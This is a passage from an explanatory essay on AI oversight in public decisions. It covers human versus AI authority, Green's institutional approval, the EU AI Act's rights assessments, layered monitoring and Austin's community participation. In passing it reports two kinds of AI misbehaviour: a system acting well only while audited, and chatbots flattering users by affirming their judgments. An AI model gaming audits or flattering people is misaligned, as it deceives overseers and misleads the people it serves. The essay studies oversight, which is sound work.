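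The last row of the table concerns the complaint that nobody asks whether to use AI at all. Natarajan and colleagues say that designers must ask whether AI is necessary for a task people already do, what it would improve and what hazards it would bring. Shneiderman gives the example of putting a small dishwasher beside an older person's dinner table instead of building a robot to carry the plates to the dishwasher. The benefits office might similarly find that a clearer question about previous addresses prevented more mistakes than a better score. But designers would be asking themselves these questions, and neither proposal gives anyone the job of stopping a project when the answers are bad.

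### Is the loop still misleading?

Wilson and colleagues find Natarajan and colleagues' distinction useful, but their objection to the loop metaphor also applies to Shneiderman's slogan, because reversing the phrase keeps the loop. The slogan also hides differences in practice. Two benefits offices could both claim to have AI in the loop even if caseworkers in one saw the score before opening the file and those in the other saw it only after reaching a view.

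They also worry that the word "collaboration" encourages people to treat a machine as a person. Shneiderman has similarly argued that computers are not teammates.

This objection weakens the slogan more than the proposal. An office can settle who decides, what happens by default and how to measure the results without mentioning a loop. Shneiderman's two scales don't depend on the metaphor either, and they separate human control from automation, which the older list of levels had combined.

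### Which humans are at the centre?

"Human-centred" is also a vague term. Hardly anyone calls their own work machine-centred, and even a fully automatic benefits system serves purposes people chose. Ministers who want less fraud and claimants who want to be paid are all human. Calling one design more human than another requires some account of human values, and people disagree about those. Because the term is vague, a company can easily endorse it without changing anything.

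James Landay, the other co-host of the Stanford conference, offered a partial answer when he proposed designing for the user, the community and society. With a self-driving car, this means considering the person at the console, the cyclists and pedestrians nearby, and the effect on cities. Landay cited research in Texas that predicted self-driving cars would worsen congestion as people moved further from work, and asked whether the money might be better spent on public transport. Axios' *The smartest AI is dumb without people* (2022) extends the idea to criminal sentencing, where an algorithm must serve victims, perpetrators and society as well as the judge it advises.

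Another speaker, Michael Bernstein, presented "jury learning", a method in which developers specify which people or groups determine an AI's prediction, and in what proportions. The method makes the choice of jurors visible but does not settle who they should be.

Considering people's interests is still different from giving them control. In the steroid example, the physician is in charge and the patient mainly supplies information. In the reversed benefits office, the caseworker would gain considerable power, while the claimant would gain a chance to explain. "Humans in charge" therefore tends to mean professionals in charge. That may be an improvement for claimants, but the answer to "which humans?" is much the same as before.

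### Could the label change and the practice stay the same?

The benefits office could rename its reviewer a "decision-maker" and its system an "assistant" without changing the screen or giving the reviewer more time per file. Austria's employment service did something similar when it responded to criticism by calling its algorithm a "second opinion".

Papers already use these terms inconsistently. In *Reversing the Paradigm* (2025), Spera and Agrawal describe a call-centre product made by their own company, Minerva CQ. The product gives staff prompts and information during calls, and staff can override its suggestions. Spera and Agrawal call this human in the loop, but by Natarajan and colleagues' definition it is AI in the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adopts that definition, then describes a move in the opposite direction,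 towards AI agents that make most routine decisions and refer exceptions to people.

Companies can also use similar technology in different ways. Forlizzi told the Stanford conference that Amazon and UPS both monitor their delivery drivers. She said Amazon more often managed them by algorithm, which had led to questionable firings, while people at UPS reviewed the data and had a process for correcting errors.

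The remedy is to check what the caseworkers do, whatever the arrangement is called. The office could switch the AI off for a week and see whether the caseworkers could still do their jobs. It could also compare the notes they made before consulting the AI with their final decisions. If the notes were blank, or the decisions nearly always moved towards the AI's answer, the caseworkers would in practice be reviewing the AI's answers.

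### When the AI is better, or works alone for days

Altman's default is hardest to defend where the AI does a task better than people. In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance on average, although the person nearly always made the final decision. The person seldom ran the wider process, so the experiments didn't test the whole proposal, but they show that having a person make the final decision does not in itself improve decisions.

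Human control can also be slow. Spera and Agrawal argue for the opposite arrangement, in which AI leads and people guide it, because they say waiting for people creates a bottleneck and supervising several agents overloads them. They report that call centres cut the average time per call by 20–40% and resolved 10–20% more problems on the first call. These figures don't support their argument well, because the centres used Minerva CQ, a product in which people keep the authority. The figures also come from a company that sells the product, and the paper describes no control group.

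Many users of AI agents seem to have already given up approving every step. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", which are specifications that let a coding agent continue without step-by-step prompts. Only 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, affected live software, involved money or reached outside the system. A person who had to approve every edit an agent made over several days would either hold up the work or stop reading. The paper also warns that users trust plausible plans too easily, and recommends placing the human check on the irreversible step. The collection shows how people set up their agents, but not how well this division of work turns out.

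One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected AI to take over much of the routine work of checking systems, leaving people to define what a product should be. This is a form of nesting, in which people choose the goal, the AI works alone within limits, and a person returns for irreversible steps. Natarajan and colleagues say that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, fit more easily into arrangements where the AI acts and people monitor it. Shneiderman also accepts low human control for some tasks, if designers test the system extensively and keep monitoring it.

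These replies defend only a weaker version of the reversal. Someone who sets an agent's limits on Monday and returns on Friday controls the purpose of the work but may have little idea what happened in between. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person's involvement is mostly anticipatory. Such involvement may be enough for software that the person can test on Friday and discard if it fails.

In the benefits office, an AI could reasonably spend days comparing 10,000 claims with tax records if it produced only a list. It would probably do this better than any caseworker, and a mistake on the list would do little harm until somebody acted on it. But if the office wrongly stopped a payment, a claimant with no savings could lose their home before the error was corrected. The fact that would clear them, such as a year spent living with relatives, may not be in any record, so somebody has to ask. An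 AI could ask too, and might do it well. The case for having a caseworker ask is therefore less about accuracy than about giving the claimant a person who can change the decision and must answer for it.

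## Should an organisation have to justify the AI before adding a reviewer?

Putting people in charge of the work still doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a system. Green would supply that power by reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight will work. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the agency's case. Green calls this institutional oversight and intends it for high-stakes government decisions.

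### How institutional oversight works

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses cross what Green calls "red lines", meaning they are unjust however accurate the algorithm is. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which several American cities have banned. If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

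Discretion matters because an algorithm follows rules fixed in advance. Balancing conflicting goals in an unusual case requires more freedom than such rules allow, while a pure prediction may require no discretion. In Green's sense, an algorithm is trustworthy, whether or not staff trust it, if tests on the task in question show that it is accurate and fair, if the agency can properly measure the outcome the algorithm predicts, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.

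| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, and use the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, and use the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also test the combination. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the system. The agency should adopt the system only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can do the checking expected of them. Its report must also include a plan for monitoring the system in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green would assume that human oversight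 does not work until the agency proves otherwise.

The agency then publishes its report and seeks approval. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want surveillance technology must publish a report on its purpose, effects and governance, and the City Council discusses it in public before accepting or rejecting the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend "notice and comment", the procedure American agencies use to make regulations. An agency announces a proposal, takes public comments, and explains how the final rule responds to them.

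These procedures differ more than Green acknowledges. The City Council can refuse a department's request. Under notice and comment, a court may check whether the agency took the comments seriously, but the agency makes the final decision. It could therefore answer every objection and still adopt the algorithm.

### The benefits office makes its case

Looking for improper claims probably doesn't cross a red line. How much discretion is needed depends on which decision the office wants help with. Choosing which files to read first needs little discretion, but deciding whether to stop a payment needs much more, because the caseworker has to judge whether a gap in someone's address history has an innocent explanation.

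The system would be unlikely to qualify as trustworthy for either purpose, because two in five of its flags are wrong, it wrongly flags women born abroad at five times the rate of everyone else, and the provider may refuse to let anyone inspect it. People should decide alone whether to stop payments, according to Green's table. The office could still use the system to choose files if tests showed that this helped.

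Suppose the office currently checks 500 claims at random. Its caseworkers find every improper claim in that sample, but wrongly stop payments to 5% of the honest claimants they check. With the system, a reviewer overturns 58% of the false flags, as in the last heart-sound block, and never clears an improper claim.

| | Improper claims missed | Honest claimants stopped | Total cost if the mistakes are equally bad | Total cost if a wrongful stop is nine times worse |
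|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 380 | 24 | 404 | 596 |
| System and reviewer | 100 | 84 | 184 | 856 |

The system catches 280 more improper claims but wrongly stops 60 more payments, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful stop is less than about 4.7 times as bad as a missed claim. Green leaves the meaning of "improves" to the context of each decision. The office would have to publish the meaning it chooses, so that claimants could dispute it. At present that choice may be hidden in a threshold the provider sets.

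Testing could also reveal a better design. The office might mix flagged files with ordinary ones and hide the flags, so caseworkers would have no verdict to defer to. If they still wrongly stopped only 5% of honest claimants, about 10 of the 200 who were falsely flagged would lose their payments, instead of 84. The true figure would probably be higher, because honest claims that the computer flags may also look suspicious to a person, but the office could measure it using closed files.

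A council with powers like those in Cambridge could then approve the system for choosing files but reject automatic suspensions. It could also withhold approval until the provider had dealt with the false flags against women born abroad.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

The closest duty in EU law is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI, along with deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that many high-risk uses with similar implications for equality, such as managing employees, do not trigger the duty.

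According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on the European Commission's help site for the act, the deployer's assessment must cover:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it will implement human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
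- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

Much of this overlaps with Green's report, but on human oversight the deployer only has to describe its measures. The benefits office could write that a trained officer reviews every flag and give no evidence of how many false flags the officer catches. The list also doesn't include a reason for using AI in the first place.

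The assessment cannot stop a deployment by itself. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, but does not have to wait for permission under Article 27. Public involvement is optional. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, part of the act's preamble, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

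The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authority, if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, though this depends on the deployer noticing the danger. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, which would leave member states free to scrutinise systems more strictly before deployment. If so, a national government could add an approval step like Green's.

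Nobody yet knows how the assessments will work in practice, because the duty applies only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on the questionnaire deployers will have to complete. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems.

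EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine campaign groups, warns that systems already on the market by December 2027 may avoid the full high-risk rules unless they are substantially modified. This gives providers a reason to sell their systems early. Public authorities have a separate transitional deadline of 2 August 2030.

### Canada's directive and safety licensing

Canada has a national counterpart, its directive on automated decisions by federal agencies. Green lists the 2021 version among the policies that require agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance. It also requires a person to make the final decision when a system is high-risk. But Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people and the algorithm worked together, or to win public approval before using the algorithm. On that evidence, a Canadian agency had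 to examine its algorithm but could rely on human oversight without testing whether it helped.

Crootof and colleagues compare the 2021 draft of the AI Act with rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where an authority either regulates the product directly or can refuse to license it. Under the draft, by contrast, providers of many high-risk systems would assess and certify their own systems. Crootof and colleagues also object that the draft split responsibility between the provider, who builds the system, and the organisation that uses it, so nobody was responsible for the combination of person and machine. The draft did not require the organisation to train its overseers or protect them from fatigue.

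The final act partly fixes this. Deployers must now assign oversight to people who have the necessary training, and must support them, as Taylor Wessing explains. But a reviewer can be competent without any evidence that the reviewer and the system work well together, so the gap Green identified remains.

### Oversight as a set of relationships

Approval covers the decision to start using the system. Somebody still has to notice if it goes wrong while running, and two accounts from 2026 treat this as a job for an organisation instead of a lone reviewer.

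Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends mainly on relationships between people. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from networks of interaction. Research on human-AI collaboration usually treats expertise as something a professional possesses and can apply anywhere. If Banks is right, choosing a knowledgeable person to review the AI's output is not enough to create good oversight.

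Banks discusses the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken the relationships among colleagues. For example, a caseworker who sees a precise risk score may not ask a colleague about an odd file. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and argues that professionals who get used to such agreement may become less tolerant of criticism.

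Developers need these relationships too, because they tend to design from their own cultural perspective. Professionals can help them choose and correct data, monitor models and adapt a system to the profession's values. In the benefits office, a reviewer who had lunch with other caseworkers might learn that they had all cleared women who once lived with relatives. If the reviewer could also phone the developer, the developer might change how the system treats address gaps.

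Banks offers a theory and does not test whether stronger relationships reduce errors. The finding about flattery came from chatbots, so it does not apply to a system that only produces a fraud score. People also defer to wrong advice from human experts, so colleagues can mislead each other. Still, the theory describes a loss that an accuracy test would not measure. An office could buy a better system and lose the conversations through which its staff learn to question it.

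### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose a more formal structure for the organisation. They place real-time, systemic and compliance oversight above the task layer, where people and AI do the work. At each level, overseers monitor the work, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effect. Overseers who lack the power to solve a problem can pass it to another level.

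For the benefits office, the arrangement might look like this:

| Level | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reviewer | Each flagged file | Clear the flag, or report a pattern |
| Systemic | An analyst | False flags by group, and a sample of unflagged claims | Change the threshold, or have the provider retrain the system |
| Compliance | A legal officer | Complaints, appeals and legal duties | Order the office to suspend the system |

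The framework also helps to diagnose failures. To monitor well, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. The reviewer who never sees the unflagged women born abroad lacks information, so training in interpreting files would not help. The analyst has the information but could do little if only the provider can change the threshold.

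Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, which suggests that the template can expose confusion about who is responsible. They did not measure whether using it reduces harm, and they accept that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test. They also say that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

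The layers complement Green's proposal by specifying who would carry out the monitoring plan it requires. But without Green's approval step, an organisation could fill in every layer for a system it should not have bought.

### Moving liability to the institution

An organisation has less reason to justify its AI if the reviewer takes the blame for the AI's errors, as happens in a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues give an example from American medicine. In response to the opioid crisis, many states required doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before supplying controlled drugs. Appriss, the company behind it, insisted that its NarxCare score did not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overruled a high score risked prosecution for overprescribing, so doctors had a strong personal reason not to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Researchers worried that it mistook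 cancer patients for people collecting drugs from several doctors.

Several critics, including Abulibdeh and colleagues and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, would therefore shift more liability to the institutions. Crootof and colleagues suggest making companies bear the costs of the harmful technologies they use. Green would still hold operators partly accountable, but less so where the agency should not have used the algorithm or could not reasonably expect staff to oversee it. After a failure, the first question would then be whether the organisation should have adopted the system.

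Liability could also change whether proper review is worth paying for. Proper review of all 500 files costs €10,000, which the threat of appeals may not justify. Suppose an independent auditor checked a random quarter of stopped payments and the office owed €500 for each wrongful one the auditor found. Without review, the auditor would find about 50 of the 200 mistakes, and the office would owe about €25,000. Proper review would be cheaper even if nobody appealed.

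Liability works less well for a public body, which would pay from taxes while its managers might lose nothing. An office that paid for wrongly stopping payments but not for missing fraud might also stop too few. And compensation comes too late for a claimant who has already lost a home. Liability can therefore strengthen the reasons for testing a system in advance, but it is a poor replacement for testing.

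### Delay, cost and paperwork

Proper testing takes time. If 20 caseworkers each judged 100 closed files at 20 minutes per file, the test would take about 667 hours, as long as reviewing four batches of 500 flags. Crootof and colleagues warn that detailed regulation of people and machines is expensive and will not always be worthwhile. Green addresses this by limiting the procedure to high-stakes uses, which would surely include stopping someone's income but not sorting the office's post.

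Offices that use the same system could share some of the work of justifying it. Article 27 already lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. But Green notes that how staff respond to an algorithm depends on local details, so an office that gives reviewers two minutes per file should not use results from one that gives them twenty.

Assessment can also turn into paperwork. The EU already requires data protection impact assessments, which are supposed to consider all fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a note saying that, in practice, these assessments cover rights other than data protection only to a limited extent. EDRi and its co-signatories similarly say that most organisations concentrate on data security. The amended AI Act lets deployers refer to these documents in their fundamental rights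 assessments, and the campaign groups fear that some will do little else.

The note Rijo quotes is Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which advises applicants for EU research funding and is not official EU guidance. Its method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and does not average the results. Under this method, the benefits office could not use excellent data security to offset discrimination against women born abroad. This makes a bad result harder to hide, though an office could still underrate the risk. Requiring test results on planted errors would be a stronger safeguard, because such results are harder to copy from another form.

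### Weak reviewing bodies and changing systems

A public body can also approve a bad system. Councillors may not understand the tests, or may want the savings too much to refuse. Claimants are a minority, and other voters might accept 84 wrongful stops in exchange for less fraud. Green admits that strong public participation remains "an open challenge". Red lines offer some protection because they rule out certain uses even if they are popular.

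Managers could even use the approval as a new excuse, saying that the council voted for their system. But a published report would at least record what they knew and promised. If they had told the council that reviewers would catch most false flags, and then never measured whether they did, critics could hold that specific failure against them.

Outside bodies need information to make such criticisms. EDRi and its co-signatories complain that the amended AI Act makes fundamental rights bodies rely more on market surveillance authorities for documents, which may delay access. A body that cannot see the test data is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only a score.

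Approval can also go out of date. The office might get approval to use the system for sorting files and later let it suspend payments, or the provider might retrain the system. Article 27 requires an update when the deployer "considers" that something in its assessment has changed, so the organisation that would have to do the update decides whether one is needed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) recommends updating assessments after any material change in the model, provider or context, and tracking errors, workload and complaints in between. It also recommends that organisations identify their exit options before deployment, which matters because an office that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot easily switch the system off.

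Requiring the council to vote again after every software update would be impractical, especially for language models that providers revise often. The council could instead approve the permitted use, the threshold and the maximum error rates. The office would rerun its tests after an update and return to the council only if it wanted to change those terms or could no longer meet them.

### When the existing process is worse

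The burden of proof falls only on the new system, which could protect bad human decisions. In the study of bail judges, nine in ten did worse than the algorithm alone would have. A long inquiry into whether the algorithm is trustworthy does not help a defendant whom a poor judge would wrongly detain. Similarly, a breast screening programme that waited a year to adopt the AI-supported procedure from the Swedish trial would probably miss some cancers it could have found.

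Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its process in other ways, and that it can rely on people alone without giving them unlimited discretion. The benefits office could, for example, rewrite its form or require a second signature before stopping a payment. This is a good reply when the office has the money and the will to make such changes, but if it has neither, claimants get the old process and its mistakes.

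The Swedish trial suggests a better answer, because it tested the existing procedure alongside the new one. The benefits office could likewise test its caseworkers on closed files with known answers and publish their error rates beside the system's. It could also run the system for a few months without letting it affect any payments. If the system then did better by the office's published standard, the case for delay would be weak. If the caseworkers also did badly, the office would know it needed to change its process whether or not it bought any AI.

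## Can the people affected share authority over the system?

Under Green's procedure, a council could approve the benefits system despite its 200 false flags, because most voters do not claim benefits. Some writers would therefore give the people affected by a system authority over it, including the power to pause it. They disagree about whether society as a whole or the groups most harmed by the system's errors should hold that authority.

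### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that a human in the loop can catch a system's mistakes and answer for the harm they cause. Rahwan thinks this is enough when everybody wants the same result. For example, a pilot who watches an autopilot serves passengers who all want to land safely. But a self-driving car that protects its passengers better may put pedestrians at greater risk, and no operator can settle how much risk pedestrians should bear.

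Rahwan sums up the alternative, society in the loop (SITL), as human in the loop (HITL) plus a social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement under which people accept a government's power in return for order and protection. Rahwan says that for an algorithm with wide effects, society must agree on how to trade values against each other, such as security against privacy, and how to divide the benefits and burdens among groups. Engineers then need that agreement in a form they can program, and somebody has to check that the system follows it.

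Rahwan reviews possible tools for each step. Rahwan and colleagues ran an online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars to learn what people value, and it had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. Designers could settle conflicts with voting methods or with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of people choosing rules without knowing what place in society they would occupy. Auditors could check compliance by sending made-up applications to a hiring system. Rahwan warns that a system might behave well only during the audit, as some cars did in emissions tests, so auditors must also watch it in ordinary use.

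Rawls's idea clearly implies that the benefits office should keep paying until the claimant has replied, whatever most voters prefer. Someone who might turn out to be either a taxpayer or an honest claimant with no savings would compare the worst outcomes. An improper payment costs each taxpayer very little, but a family whose payments are wrongly stopped could lose its home. Applied strictly, however, the same reasoning would forbid the office to stop any payment that had the slightest chance of being proper. Rahwan makes a similar point about roads, where a speed limit of zero would prevent every accident but make cars useless.

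Society in the loop works slowly, and Rahwan compares it to public feedback on legislation rather than to checks on individual decisions. It also doesn't solve the claimants' main problem, because a society can knowingly agree to a contract that treats a minority badly.

### The Theory of Interrogative Reasoning

Styles and colleagues start with the people closest to the harm. Their Theory of Interrogative Reasoning comes from the work of Measure, an organisation in Austin, Texas, that Styles founded to support community-led evaluation. They argue that ethical failure in AI is mainly a problem of power, belief and timing, and they ask three questions:

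- Who is close enough to a harm to spot it early and describe it clearly?
- Whom do institutions believe when someone presents evidence of harm?
- When do the people who noticed it get enough access to shape, pause or redirect the system?

They derive five principles from these questions:

1. People close to a harm can identify it first, and their experience is a form of expertise.
2. Accountability needs several people, because one distant decision-maker cannot properly examine what others live through.
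3. Questioning has to continue, because bias changes as a system grows and its surroundings change.
4. Warnings lead to change only if the institution believes the people who give them.
5. Even an accurate warning achieves little if it comes too late or the institution is slow to act.

Styles and colleagues would build these principles into checkpoints, starting with the written questions about benefits, risks and success that developers would answer before training.

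| Stage | What Styles and colleagues propose | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Affected people help to define the problem | A claimants' group explains why people who have just moved country have gaps in their address history |
| During development | Developers test scenarios with people close to the harm | Women who once lived with relatives submit made-up claims and see which ones the system flags |
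| Release | Developers release the system in stages, with compulsory intervals for questions | The office starts with 1,000 claims and meets the group before going further |
| Use | Unusual data or reports from the community can trigger a pause | Ten similar complaints in a month suspend the flags until somebody investigates |

This proposal differs from ordinary consultation because it includes the power to pause. Styles and colleagues say that questioning a system is only symbolic if it cannot change the system's incentives. They also want engineers, managers, specialists and community representatives to share the power to decide what counts as valid evidence. Jameson (2025) makes a related recommendation that city governments involve affected communities from the design stage and create new ways to contest AI systems.

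### What changed in Austin

Measure, the City of Austin and the Austin AI Alliance tried a version of shared authority in a project called Communities in the Loop. About 409 residents took part in five meetings during 2025 and 2026. The city announced that one meeting would include an overview of its work with AI, an "AI 101" lesson and a listening session led by Measure (City of Austin, 2025). Styles and colleagues describe the participants as "cogovernors" and say that the published briefs directly informed recommendations for city policy.

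Measure presented its report to the city's Technology Commission on 8 July 2026. GatherGov's *Austin, Texas Development News* (2026), an automated summary of public meetings, lists six recommendations:

- set up a permanent community advisory structure for AI;
- publish a register of the AI the city uses;
- maintain human oversight;
- expand teaching about AI;
- develop ways for the public to hold the city accountable;
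- include environmental justice in AI governance.

City of Austin's *Meetings of the Technology Commission* (2026) records that the commission backed these recommendations on 9 September, so the briefs influenced a public body. But the commission reviews technology issues and makes recommendations, and the City Council does not appear to have voted on these.

Some of the six recommendations repeated what the city had already planned. In April 2025, the council had told staff to require human review for every use of AI. In a memo that December, *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025), the city's chief information officer promised a register of AI systems and described AI classes the city was already supporting. A permanent advisory structure would be a more substantial change, but it would still only advise. None of the recommendations, as GatherGov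 summarises them, would let residents suspend a system.

The council's April resolution was stronger on that point, telling staff to immediately suspend any tool found to have discriminatory bias until it was fixed. Laake replied that complying with a new Texas law, House Bill 149, would meet most of the resolution's requirements. That law bans AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. A system like the one in the benefits office, whose bias against women born abroad may be unintended, might not break the state ban, but the resolution would seem to require staff to suspend it.

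The city had also promised a process that residents could use to report AI errors, bias and abuse. Open Government Partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability* names Measure among the institutions involved and gives December 2025 as the date for starting the process. Laake's memo of 23 December described the project as still under way and did not mention the residents' meetings.

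Residents had more success on surveillance policy. *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the city twice withdrew a $2 million contract for security trailers around its parks after opposition. On the day of the second withdrawal, 5 February 2026, the council unanimously supported the TRUST Act, a plan to regulate the city's surveillance technology. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026) reports that everyone who spoke about it during public comment supported it, though one council member complained of having only three days to understand a 17-page policy. The resulting ordinance passed 10–0 on 23 April, according to the vote-tracking site Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

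Austin's city departments must now publish a report and get the council's approval before they use technology such as camera drones or number-plate readers. They must also review the surveillance technology they already have and get rid of anything that breaks the rules (Bradshaw, in *What To Know About Austin’s TRUST Act*). Nearby Pflugerville passed rules on AI and surveillance in October, after public concern and the cancellation of a camera contract (Leh, 2026, in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

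Thompson and Bradshaw trace Austin's new rules to the dispute over park cameras, and Thompson also mentions earlier debates about number-plate readers. Neither credits Measure's meetings. The arrangement resembles Green's more than the one Styles and colleagues want, because residents objected but elected councillors made the decision. It also might not help benefit claimants. The February resolution, City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), excluded departments' case and record management systems from its definition of surveillance technology, so it might not cover software that scores claims.

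State law may restrict what local bodies can do. UT Austin's *Ethics First* (2026) notes that House Bill 149 limits how local governments can regulate AI systems and the companies that develop them. A community board that tried to suspend a private employer's hiring software may be more likely to run into those limits than one that advised the city on what to buy.

### A pilot with thirteen organisations

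Measure is now testing the theory as a research method with thirteen community-led organisations, which it helps for free. Each organisation plans a research project in twelve steps. At each step, its team discusses ideas with a facilitator, and an AI system writes a draft based on the discussion and outside data. The team then checks the draft for stereotypes, cultural misreadings, missing groups, invented facts and "deficit framing" (describing people only by what they lack). The AI revises the draft in response.

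Styles and colleagues say the results are not yet complete. The pilot might show that a group notices problems an individual reviewer would miss. If the AI describes refugees only as victims, people who have been refugees are well placed to object. But the team still corrects a draft the AI has written, so the method keeps part of the arrangement that Styles and colleagues criticise. A team could defer to the draft, as participants in the heart-sound experiment deferred to the AI's advice.

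Measure could test whether teams catch more errors than individual reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many each catches. Even a good result would not show whether communities can govern a public system. The organisations are planning their own projects, so they do not have to persuade an agency that wants to keep its software or a provider that could lose a contract.

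### Is closeness to harm a kind of expertise?

The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of kerb ramps to argue that designing technology in response to affected residents' concerns can protect everyone's rights. People who walk easily may not notice that a kerb has no ramp, but wheelchair users notice at once. If planners listen to them and build the ramp, it also helps parents with pushchairs, cyclists and delivery workers.

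The comparison only partly fits the benefits office, because claimants can't see their scores the way a wheelchair user can see a kerb. But suppose one in five of the wrongly flagged women born abroad asked a local association for help. The association would hear ten similar stories and learn why the women's address histories had gaps. It might recognise the pattern well before the reviewer did.

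But the association could not work out an error rate from ten stories; it would need the office's records. Nobody would come to the association about the 100 improper claims the system missed, and people who were owed more money might not realise it. Being close to one kind of harm therefore does little to help people find the system's other mistakes.

Affected people can also raise questions that a city needs to answer before it signs a contract, as a mother did in the dispute over Austin's park cameras. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council removes agenda item to vote on AI security cameras*, she objects that she has no way to check how secure images of her daughter at a public pool would be. She also compares the cameras with a chatbot that people had used to make disturbing images of children, though that is little evidence of how these cameras worked. The TRUST resolution requires departments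 to state who can access the data and how they will protect it.

People with experience of the work can also improve a design. UT Austin reports that university researchers preparing AI training for Austin's city employees had to revise or drop some early case studies after employees explained how their jobs worked. The researchers would probably not have found the problems alone. However, the participants were staff, not residents, and better case studies do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

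Styles and colleagues argue that closeness to harm should confer "standing, not suspicion". This is convincing if standing means that an institution must investigate a report and explain what it found. It would go too far if standing meant that the institution must accept the report as correct, since two people harmed by the same system can give different accounts of the cause.

Their principles on belief and timing also make the theory hard to test. The theory would seem to have worked if Austin's council adopted Measure's recommendations, but if the council ignored them, Styles and colleagues could say that it had not believed residents or that the timing was wrong. A better test would compare similar systems built with and without the checkpoints and count the mistakes each made about different groups. Most recent guidance on public participation offers no such comparison. MetroLab (2025),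 for example, recommends public forums, online platforms and resident advisory boards, and counts the process as a success when communities can shape decisions, even though their influence could make the system less accurate.

### Who speaks for a community?

Austin has nearly a million people, so roughly one in 2,400 residents took part in Communities in the Loop. Participants can identify a problem without being a perfect sample, but they can't consent on behalf of everyone else. The November meeting ran from 5:30 to 8 pm on a weekday, which would have excluded some people who work evenings or look after children.

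Choosing participants at random would make a panel more representative but could make it less informed. Out of 10,000 claimants, a random sample of 409 would include only about two of the 50 wrongly flagged women born abroad. Recruiting through a migrants' association would find more of them, but the association's director might speak for women who had never met her. In Measure's pilot, each organisation's executive director leads its team. An agency could reduce this problem by using both methods, with targeted groups to find harms and a broader panel to weigh them.

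Communities can also want incompatible things. Suppose the claimants' group persuades the benefits office to ignore gaps in address history, and wrongful flags against women born abroad fall from 50 to 10. If managers still want 500 flags, the system has to flag 40 other people. If those are all honest claimants from other groups, the change has moved 40 wrongful flags onto those groups without reducing the total.

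| Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 600 women born abroad | 50 (8.3%) | 10 (1.7%) |
| 9,000 others | 150 (1.7%) | 190 (2.1%) |

The new system is fairer by most standards, but 40 people who were safe before now risk losing their payments, so they are close to the harm too. Styles and colleagues recommend deliberation among everyone involved but give no rule for what happens if it fails. Rahwan treats such conflicts as the central problem and suggests voting methods, though different methods can produce different results from the same preferences. The groups might also agree that managers should stop demanding 500 flags. That would remove much of the conflict, but only if the groups had authority over that target.

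### Unpaid work and technical knowledge

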